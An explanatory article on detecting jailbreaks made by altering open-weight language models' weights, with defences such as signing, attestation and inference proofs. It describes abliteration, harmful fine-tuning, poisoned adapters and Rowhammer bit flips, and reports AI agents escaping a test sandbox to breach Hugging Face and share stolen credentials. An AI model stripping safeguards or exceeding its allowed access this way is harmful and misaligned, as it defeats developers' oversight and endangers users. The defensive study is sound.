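# Detecting Jailbreaks Made by Changing a Language Model's Weights

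## How weights are changed to remove refusals, and what a trace would be

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the program consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it computes. Even a small model has billions of them. A developer who releases an "open-weight" model publishes these numbers as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. A parameter-level jailbreak is a change to the weights that makes the model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, such as requests for malware or for help with fraud.

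The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by matrices of weights and adds the result to the lists it received. The intermediate lists are called activations. The model computes new activations for each prompt using the same weights.

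After its first training on huge amounts of text, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further to do so. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: training on example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct optimization on people's preferences between answers. All of them change the weights. Refusal behavior is therefore stored in the same matrices as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and a checker cannot detect its removal by looking for a missing safety module.

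In the better-known kind of jailbreak, a user gets the model to answer a forbidden request by wrapping it in a role-play, a cipher or another language. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, distinguishes these prompt jailbreaks, which take skill to write and which a provider may patch, from permanent changes to the weights, which produce a model that complies by design and that people can share freely. The two kinds also leave evidence in different places. After a prompt jailbreak, the developer's weights are unchanged and the odd wording is in the conversation log. After a parameter-level jailbreak, the model answers plainly worded requests, so the user's side of the log may look ordinary. Any trace of the tampering itself lies in the weights, or in their effects on activations and answers.

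### The refusal direction

Much of the work on such traces starts from one measurement. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

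$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $D$ is a set of prompts. For example, a toy model's activations might have only two numbers each, averaging (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages would be (2, 0), so only the first number would distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

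The formula gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position after the user's instruction. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a smaller set of prompts and kept the one that best suppressed and induced refusal. This vector is the refusal direction. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous". The direction therefore helps to cause refusals, which makes it a natural thing for an attacker to target and for a checker to examine.

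Refusal probably involves more than one direction, though. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) cites later work that finds a cone of refusal directions, and notes that measuring along one of them captures only part of an edit that removes several.

### Four families of change

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new examples. A full fine-tune can change every weight, typically by a small amount. Removing safety behaviour this way takes little money or time. Sokhansanj cites one team that stripped most of the safety behaviour from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that did the same to Llama 2 with 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. The harmful examples can also be a small share of the training set. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026)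 mixed 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs into a training set of 5,000 examples. After this training, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 82% to 4%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 100% to 6%.

Anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can fine-tune it. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also alter a model by uploading training data, without ever seeing its weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model to an ordinary task and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. How often this happens is hard to say in general. After Li and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 harmless instructions, the models' refusal rates were 95% and 99%, which was higher than before training for the Llama model.

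No model in TamperBench resisted a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special training to resist tampering. They searched 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, and accepted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. The worst attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

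Abliteration edits the weights directly so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction. It requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. The edit changes every matrix that writes into the model's running activations, which Coalson and colleagues count as 0.7 billion to 23.4 billion weights, depending on the model. Each matrix loses only the part of its output that points along one direction, so the edit changes many weights in a very regular way. It has little effect on general ability. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on a broad knowledge test before the edit and 79.8 after, although its truthfulness score fell by 2.3 points. An abliterated model still follows instructions, including instructions to behave safely. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests when it had its default system prompt (the standing text that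 tells a model how to act) and 79.9% when it did not.

Abliterating a model requires its whole weights file, which suggests that an uploader or whoever hosts the model did it. Until late 2025, it also required some knowledge of how these models work internally. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the free tool Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models.

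A poisoned adapter is an add-on to a model. The common LoRA type leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and supplies an addition $\Delta W$, so the combined model uses $W + \Delta W$. The adapter takes little storage because $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 adapter stores about 131,000 numbers. Merging the adapter into $W$ may change nearly every entry, but a checker who subtracts the original matrix can see that the change combines only 16 independent patterns.

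Lelle (2026) explains in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, which users download, merge into a base model and deploy, often after only a quick sanity check. The uploader controls the training data and can test the adapter before publishing it, while the downloader sees only the weights and a description. In Lelle's experiment, the adapter turned a model into a filter for hostile prompts. Twenty-five poisoned training examples, 4.2% of the set, were enough to install a backdoor that let through every hostile prompt beginning with a certain citation, while the filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 95%. Li and colleagues used the same method to reduce refusals. Merging a poisoned adapter into Qwen3-4B cut its refusal rate on 99 test prompts from 98–99% to 9–10% and lowered its score on an ordinary reading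 task by about one percentage point. A missing refusal can also result from carelessness rather than malice. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) considers a publisher who specializes a base model that never learned to refuse and leaves safety examples out of the training data, so the released combination doesn't refuse either.

In the most extreme case, Coalson and colleagues needed to flip only one bit in each of 5 to 25 weights to make ten models comply with 80–98% of harmful test requests. So few changes suffice because some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, five of which encode an exponent. In the paper's example, flipping a low-order bit of the weight −0.1094 gives about −0.117, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about −7,168. The attacker shares the graphics processor with the victim, has ordinary user rights, and flips bits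 by disturbing the memory cells that hold the loaded model. The file on disk is unchanged, so reloading the model undoes the damage.

A hosting provider, or one of its employees, could make any of these changes. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, lists insiders among the threats, along with outsiders who replace a model's weights in a registry or during download without changing the model's name.

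### What the checker has to compare with

Changes to a file are easiest to detect when the checker has an exact copy of what it should contain. Any difference, even a single bit, then proves a change, and comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from the files) reveals it. Lelle treats base models as safe because their publishers release fixed versions that anyone can verify by hash. An adapter from a stranger has no such trusted original, because the first version anyone else sees may already be poisoned.

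Often the checker has only a trusted relative of the suspect model, such as the model it was fine-tuned from or the full-precision parent of a compressed copy. Messenger points out that hashes don't help with legitimate variants. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, changes the stored numbers throughout, and even a change of file format alters the bytes. The checker must then tell harmless differences from suspicious ones. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the refusal direction of Llama-3.1-8B, layer by layer, with that of the same model with one clean adapter or one of five backdoored adapters attached. The clean adapter shifted the direction moderately, while all five backdoored adapters shifted it much further, a difference visible without knowing the triggers. However, a single clean adapter provides little evidence of how much drift is normal.

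The comparison can work even when the reference is not the suspect model's closest relative. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the raw pretrained model instead of its true parent, so the weight difference also included all of the chat training. The share of the difference in its single strongest pattern fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the model. When Hurtado declared an already abliterated sibling to be the clean original, the audit passed both models tested this way. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the reference is genuine, and that evidence has to come from the publisher, not from the person who uploaded the suspect file.

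Without a reference, the checker can only judge whether a model looks the way such models usually do. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the checker has an adapter's weights but no training data, triggers or runs of the model. Messenger's scanner, AMS, has a mode that needs no reference and compares a chat model's activations with fixed thresholds. Checking without a reference seems to miss many more tampered models. In Hurtado's trial on model families kept out of the calibration, that mode of AMS caught 35% of the tampered models, while an activation measure that uses a reference caught 83%. The second measure also flagged more of the clean models, 27% against 6%.

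### A changed model and a model without refusals

Whether somebody changed a model and whether it still refuses are separate questions. A quantized copy differs from its original in nearly every weight but may refuse just as reliably. Messenger found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a standard release, complied with 95% of a set of 20 harmful prompts, so a test of its refusals would flag it although nobody had tampered with it. Li and colleagues had the same problem with Llama-3.2-3B, which refused at most 2% of their jailbreak prompts even before they merged the poisoned adapter. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the attack from the model's compliance rate of about 95% afterwards.

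A hash shows that a model's weights have changed but not what the change does. Comparing the weights with the original's reveals more, since abliteration and adapters leave regular patterns in the difference, but Hurtado warns that the pattern is much the same whether an edit removes refusals or strengthens them. Activations are more closely tied to refusals, but they can also mislead. Messenger describes DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 that complied with 97% of harmful requests even though its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts as clearly as an intact model's. Only a model's answers show directly whether it refuses, and only for the requests the checker tries, so a check can miss a backdoored model, which refuses until its trigger appears.

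Which of these checks is open to someone depends on access.

| What the checker can reach | Checks available | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The model file | Hash or signature | An exact published original |
| | Weight difference | A reference model |
| | Statistics of an adapter's own weights | Known clean adapters for calibration |
| Running memory | Repeated checksums of the loaded weights | A checksum from a moment when the weights were correct |
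| Activations | Separation of harmful from harmless prompts | Paired prompts and a threshold |
| | Shift of the refusal direction | Paired prompts and a reference model |
| Answers only | Compliance rate on harmful test requests | A set of requests and a way of judging the answers |
| | Statistical comparison with the original's answers | A trusted copy to run, or a record of its answers |

A hub that stores models has their files and, if it pays to run them, their activations and answers. A company that runs a model on its own machines has all four kinds of access. A customer of a remote service usually sees only the answers.

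### Scoring a detector

Most of these checks produce a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, so their detection and false-positive rates depend on the threshold for flagging a model. Suppose four tampered models score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four clean ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. Flagging everything above 5.5 catches three of the tampered models and none of the clean ones, so the detection rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four tampered models but also flags two clean ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

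The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one tampered and one clean model in which the tampered model has the higher score. The example has sixteen pairs. The tampered model that scores 3 is below the clean models that score 5 and 4, but in the other fourteen pairs the tampered model scores higher, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

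Hurtado's combined audit reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 57 tampered and 37 harmlessly modified models. At its chosen threshold, it caught 53 of the tampered models (93%) and wrongly flagged about five of the others (14%). Where tampering is rare, most of the models flagged at these rates would be clean. If 10 of every 1,000 uploads to a hub had lost their refusals, the audit would flag about 9 of them along with more than 130 clean models, and a person would have to review them all.

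A detector with a high AUROC can also be useless when few false alarms are allowed. Li and colleagues tested BEAT, a method that scores single prompts for hidden triggers, on a kind of backdoor it was not designed to detect. On one model, BEAT had an AUROC of 92.6% but caught only 1% of triggered prompts when the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean ones.

### Labelled and covert models

Models without refusals are easy to find, because most people who publish them say so. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" in names, tags and descriptions, and collected 8,608 repositories. In tests, twenty of the modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of the 8,608 repositories may contain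 models that were not modified to remove refusals.

10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results and counted 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies, mostly made by other people. Three accounts made about half of the copies. No hash can link the copies, which are two thirds of the collection, to the models they came from. Production of original models rose from about 89 a month before Heretic to about 338 a month after it. In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic on the site in July 2026. These counts use different search terms and treat copies differently, so they cannot be compared over time, and the lower July figure is not evidence of a decline.

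A model with "abliterated" in its name can be identified without a detector, so the open question for openly labelled models is what a platform should allow. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorized access or to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in October the company removed one model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber" but left up others by the same uploader.

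Covert tampering is harder to find because the model's name doesn't reveal it. A registry entry may read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the weights are something else, an adapter may do its advertised job until a trigger arrives, or the file on disk may be correct while the copy in memory has a few flipped bits. A keyword search finds none of these, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common they are. The checker is tested on labelled models, which affects the results. The 57 tampered models behind Hurtado's figures are public, and their makers had no evident reason to hide the changes. Hurtado also trained one small model specifically to evade the audit. It passed, and it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts held back for the test.

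## Proving that the weights are the published ones: hashes, signatures and attestation

A checker who has a trusted digest of the original model file can tell whether a copy differs from it without inspecting individual weights. A digest is the short string that a cryptographic hash function produces from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

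SHA-256 reads the file in blocks of 512 bits and keeps a running state of 256 bits. It mixes each block into the state through 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations, and the state after the last block is the digest. If one bit of a block changes, the rounds spread the difference across the whole state, which feeds into the calculation for every later block. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in the standard text encoding. The digest of "b" begins 3e23e816 and that of "c" begins 2e7d2c03, and the other 56 characters look just as unrelated.

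There are more possible files than digests, so two files can in principle share one. But each altered model an attacker tries has only about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of matching the published model's digest, so trial and error is infeasible. Older hash functions such as MD5 are unsuitable because people can construct pairs of files with the same digest.

The digest depends on every bit of the file and nothing else. Fine-tuning eight billion weights, abliterating the model, merging an adapter or flipping one stored bit each produces an unrelated digest. An attacker therefore can't hide a change from a hash check by keeping it small or by training the model to look normal, as Hurtado did to get past a statistical audit.

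The check has to cover more than the main weights file. An adapter or a new chat template supplied as a separate file does not change the base model's digest. A chat template is the text that software wraps around each user message, and it can contain instructions. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports on a November scan that found both poisoned templates and hidden programs in models stored as GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. One account had put an 11-megabyte Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. Comparing only the weights would miss the program, but a digest of the whole file would change.

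Hashing a model's weights is fast. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can hash a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 from NVIDIA's catalog in a little over two minutes. Getting the correct digest to compare against is harder. If a hub displays it next to the file, an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too.

### What a publisher's signature adds

A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The hub can then store the model and its signature but can't forge either.

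The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the release with its digest. One signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if someone replaces the weights, a configuration file or the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) with a version from another release.

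The publisher may sign with a long-lived key, with or without a certificate from its company, but a thief who copies the key can sign anything until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by tying signatures to identities. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system first proves its identity, or its developer's, through an ordinary login mechanism. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log. Someone at the company who watches the log can spot a model that a rogue insider has released in the company's name, but the log can't prevent such releases, although it is meant to.

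The person who verifies a signature must also know whose signature to expect, because an uploader of abliterated models can validly sign them under another name. In IBM's instructions for its Granite models, the user enters the exact IBM address that should have signed. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate from the same online service that lists the models. Obtaining the certificate once, in advance, would be safer, since a compromised server could supply a false model, signature and certificate that all match. NVIDIA also shows a "Signed" badge on its model pages, but this is only the hub's own claim, so a downloader still has to run the verification.

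A valid signature shows that the named publisher signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model was safe when the publisher signed it. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied with 95% of Messenger's harmful prompts as released, would pass the check, as would a model poisoned during training. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later step, from upload to deployment, but notes that the guarantee assumes an uncompromised training system. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimizing and packaging the model, so its signature would still be valid if someone had tampered with the model during those steps.

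Several companies now sign their own releases. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the Command models that the company hosts on Hugging Face. OpenSSF has worked with Google's hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so authors can keep using their usual tools. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for organizations that want to introduce signing in stages.

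These are a few publishers among very many. The November scan that Faisal describes covered 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have counted how many carry a signature or how many downloaders check one. Plain digests are far more common than signatures, because Git LFS, a widely used system for storing large files, identifies each file by its SHA-256 digest. This protects against a damaged download, but not against an uploader who replaces the file through the normal channel, because the new file gets its own correct digest.

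### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from the isolated environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test got into Hugging Face's production systems. By both companies' accounts, they were looking for the test's solutions. For a while it was unclear whether they had altered any of the models stored on Hugging Face.

The agents gained enough access to make the question serious. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production machines that process datasets, gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private source repository, but the change never reached a release. One agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents.

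There is no public evidence that the agents changed a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's fuller timeline of July 27, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or packages were affected.

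In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images (packaged programs) and published software were clean, but for the models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that no unauthorized software package shipped, although the agents did obtain write permissions. I still think a hidden model change from this incident is unlikely, given the detailed logs and the agents' apparent aim. If a model is signed, though, downloaders can check it without relying on anyone's logs. Someone with a stolen upload credential can replace a file but can't sign the replacement, as long as the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere.

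The agents carried out one successful substitution inside OpenAI's network, by causing a software cache to store their container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine then fetched or ran it. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute, and the same can happen to a machine that requests a model by name. Requesting the image by digest would have caused the machine to reject the substitute.

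### Quantized, converted and merged copies

Many people run only a quantized copy of the file that the publisher signed. Suppose the original contains the weights 0.12, −0.31 and 0.07, and a quantization tool rounds them to the nearest tenth. The new file stores the whole numbers 1, −3 and 1, along with the step size of 0.1. Its digest is unrelated to the original's. A checker also cannot recover the original weights and hash them, because 0.12 and 0.07 have both become 1.

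Merging an adapter also replaces the original numbers. A pure change of file format is easier to verify because it keeps every number and only arranges them differently, so a checker can read the weights from both files and compare them exactly.

The problem is large. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the distance between the signed original and the quantized copy a "verifiability gap".

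An operator who makes the copy can solve most of that problem with little effort by verifying the signature on the original, converting it, and immediately hashing or signing the result. Later checks will then reveal any change to the converted file. Other people who use the copy must still trust that the operator converted it honestly, so it is best if the original publisher makes and signs the common quantized versions itself.

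A converted copy from a stranger takes more work to check. The checker can download the original, verify its signature, repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings, and compare the two digests. If they match, the copy is a faithful conversion, whoever uploaded it. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a different version of the tool or a date that the tool wrote into the file. Some quantization methods also choose their rounding by running the model on sample text, so the checker needs the same text. Software developers have long had this problem with compiled programs, and call programs that anyone can recreate bit for bit "reproducible builds".

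The method also requires the checker to know which original to start from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face named a base model in their metadata. Some of the others were presumably trained from scratch, but many must be copies. Even when the uploader names an original, the name may be false, so Hurtado argues that the evidence has to be a hash signed by the publisher or a lineage attested by hardware.

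If repeating the conversion fails, or the settings are missing, the operator can discard the stranger's copy and use the new conversion. I think this is the most sensible course in most cases, since the operator has already made it. To reproduce a merged model, the operator needs the base, every adapter and the proportions in which to combine them. A matching digest then confirms that the model was made from those parts in those proportions, but it doesn't show whether an adapter was poisoned.

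### Attesting a running server

A customer of a remote service does not have the weights file and so cannot hash it. With hardware attestation, the customer can instead get a report, signed by the server's processor, on the software that the server started with.

Intel and AMD make server processors that can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory, closed off from the rest of the computer and from its owner. Recent NVIDIA data-center graphics processors have a similar mode. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents, such as the firmware, and the start-up software can then hash the operating system and the programs it loads. These hashes are called measurements. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing the measurements and that number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. A certificate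 from the manufacturer lets the customer check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The graphics processor signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings.

The weights are usually not part of the first measurement, since they're large and load later. To cover them, the operator can build the expected digest into the measured software, with code that hashes the weights as they load and stops if the result doesn't match. The customer can then infer from the report which program is running, and from the program which weights it accepted. But a measurement is only a digest, so the customer must be able to inspect the program and rebuild it to get the same measurement. The report also has to include the key that encrypts the customer's connection. Otherwise a provider could present a genuine report from one server and send answers from another.

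All of these measurements are taken at startup or when the weights are loaded, so they don't show that the weights in memory are still intact an hour later. Like a signature, they also don't show that the approved weights were safe.

A more basic weakness is that attestation relies on hardware that can itself be tampered with. In December 2024, a team of European researchers published BadRAM, an attack that uses about ten dollars' worth of equipment to make a memory module report a false size. Two addresses then lead to the same memory cells, which let the researchers forge attestation reports on AMD machines. AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules at start-up. In 2025, some of the same researchers got around such checks with Battering RAM, a fifty-dollar device that sits between the processor and an older type of memory. The device behaves normally during start-up and then begins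 to redirect addresses.

TEE.fail, from October 2025, extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere built a device for under $1,000 that records encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server. A provider with such a key could sign a valid report for a server that has no protection. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which depends on the host processor.

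These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against them. Attestation is therefore good evidence that the weights haven't been changed by an outside intruder, or by an employee who can log in but can't enter the data center. It is much weaker evidence that a hosting company isn't deceiving its customers, because the company owns the machines. Large cloud providers rent out servers with these features, but ordinary customers of a chatbot or model API rarely receive an attestation report to check.

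### Proving that an answer came from given weights

A provider can use a mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware to show which weights it ran. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a digest, binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights, so a company can use the method for a model whose weights are secret.

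Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (17, 23), then by the first to get (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed product by the same vector also gives (63, 143). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in the claimed product, that multiplication would have given (63, 145). Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ steps, while this check takes about $n^2$. A wrong product can pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the checker draws the random numbers from a large enough range.

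zkLLM, a system from 2024, and its successor *Sable* (2026) use a more elaborate relative of this check called the sumcheck protocol. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, of 4,096 terms in a typical layer. The protocol turns the claim about the whole sum into a claim about a sum half as long, with a new random number at each round. After 12 rounds only one term is left, and the checker compares the weights' contribution to it with the commitment. The checker never has to handle the full matrices.

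The main obstacle has been the time a proof takes, and published figures for it disagree. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and repeats an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Sable's comparison puts the same system at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, or about 0.39 seconds per token for this model. That matches the 803 seconds if the pass covered roughly 2,000 tokens. A provider can prove a finished answer in one such pass, so proving a 2,000-token answer probably takes closer to 13 minutes than 18 days.

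| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.015–0.024 seconds |
| zkLLM, by Sable's comparison | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve, on a 16-token input | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 6.5 seconds |
| DeepProve, on a 16-token input | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 33 seconds |

The DeepProve rows come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which ran that system on 32 processor threads without a graphics card. The short inputs make DeepProve look worse than it is, because going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the total time by only about 1.8. Part of Sable's lead over zkLLM comes from its newer graphics processor. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so a provider with secret weights couldn't use it as it stands. A rival system, FlashProve, does hide the weights. In Sable's comparison, FlashProve has a similar proving time for each parameter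 that a token uses, though on shorter texts.

At Sable's rate, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 31 to 48 seconds. That is practical for an occasional audit, and perhaps for a few high-stakes uses, but not yet for every message in a busy chat service. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately, with a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, compared with 4,096 in an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

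Spot checks take much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a calculation, and the checker then asks for some of them and recomputes the steps that connect them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. The evidence was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and took the checker 12 milliseconds to verify.

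Unlike a hash, a spot check catches some kinds of change more easily than others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the layers' matrices produce about 1.4 million output numbers for each token, and each weight feeds directly into only one of them. If an attacker has altered 25 weights, at most 25 outputs are inconsistent with the committed weights, and a check of 1,000 outputs chosen at random would find one of them less than 2% of the time. If 1,000 new outputs are checked for each token, the chance of catching the change reaches about 99% after 250 tokens. Abliteration is much easier to detect because it affects the matrices that write into the running activations, which produce about a fifth of the outputs. Twenty exact checks would detect it about 98% of the time.

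The provider must not be able to predict which layers will be checked. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has the provider commit to the calculation first and then prove a random selection of layers, on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (a single run for the largest). If the selection depends only on the commitment, a dishonest provider can try one commitment after another until the selection misses the altered layer. Basing the selection on public random numbers released only after the commitment prevents this.

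A checker who has the published weights can also rerun a sample of the service's answers, without using cryptography. Rerunning one answer in a hundred adds about 1% to the computation. However, graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding. This occasionally changes a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Requiring identical text would therefore cause false alarms, so methods such as DiFR's compare the results statistically.

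Unlike the other checks, a full proof covers the calculation behind a particular answer. If a bit flips in memory after loading and changes the calculation, the provider can't produce a valid proof against the original commitment. But the provider may use other weights for answers that nobody asks it to prove. Someone also has to compute the commitment from a verified copy of the published file, or the proof will show only that the provider used the weights it chose to commit to. The customer must also know the complete input, because a provider could add hidden instructions before the customer's question and give a valid proof for the two together without changing any weights.

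## Detecting bit flips while the model is running

A model's file can match the publisher's hash while the running model uses different weights, because the processor works from a copy in memory. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly enough, neighbouring rows can lose charge until some of their bits change. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write. Radiation and failing hardware also flip bits occasionally, so an operator has reason to look for flips even where an attack is unlikely.

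Coalson and colleagues posted their bit-flip jailbreak, PrisonBreak, in December 2024 and added a test on real memory when they revised the paper in 2025. The compliance rates of 80–98% on ten models come from flips made in software, which assumes that an attacker can flip any bit. But when the researchers searched eight of the many memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, they found only ten cells that would flip. Two were enough, because between flips the attack caused the victim's model to move in memory, so that a different weight lay on the weak cell each time. The attack altered 19 to 25 weights in each of five models, which then complied with 69–91% of harmful test requests.

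This attack needs a graphics card that several customers share, with error correction switched off. Giving a model its own card stops other customers from attacking it this way, but bits can still flip by accident. Keeping the exact weights private gives only limited protection. The researchers found which bits to flip on an early version of the model Tulu3, and flipping bits at the same positions in the finished version raised its compliance to 70%, without a new search.

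The jailbreak develops over successive bit flips. Llama2-7B complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests before the attack, 62.9% after ten flips and 86.8% after 25, with a sudden rise at the sixth flip. One of the Vicuna models needed only five flips. A check that runs often enough can therefore catch the tampering before it is complete.

### What a flipped weight looks like

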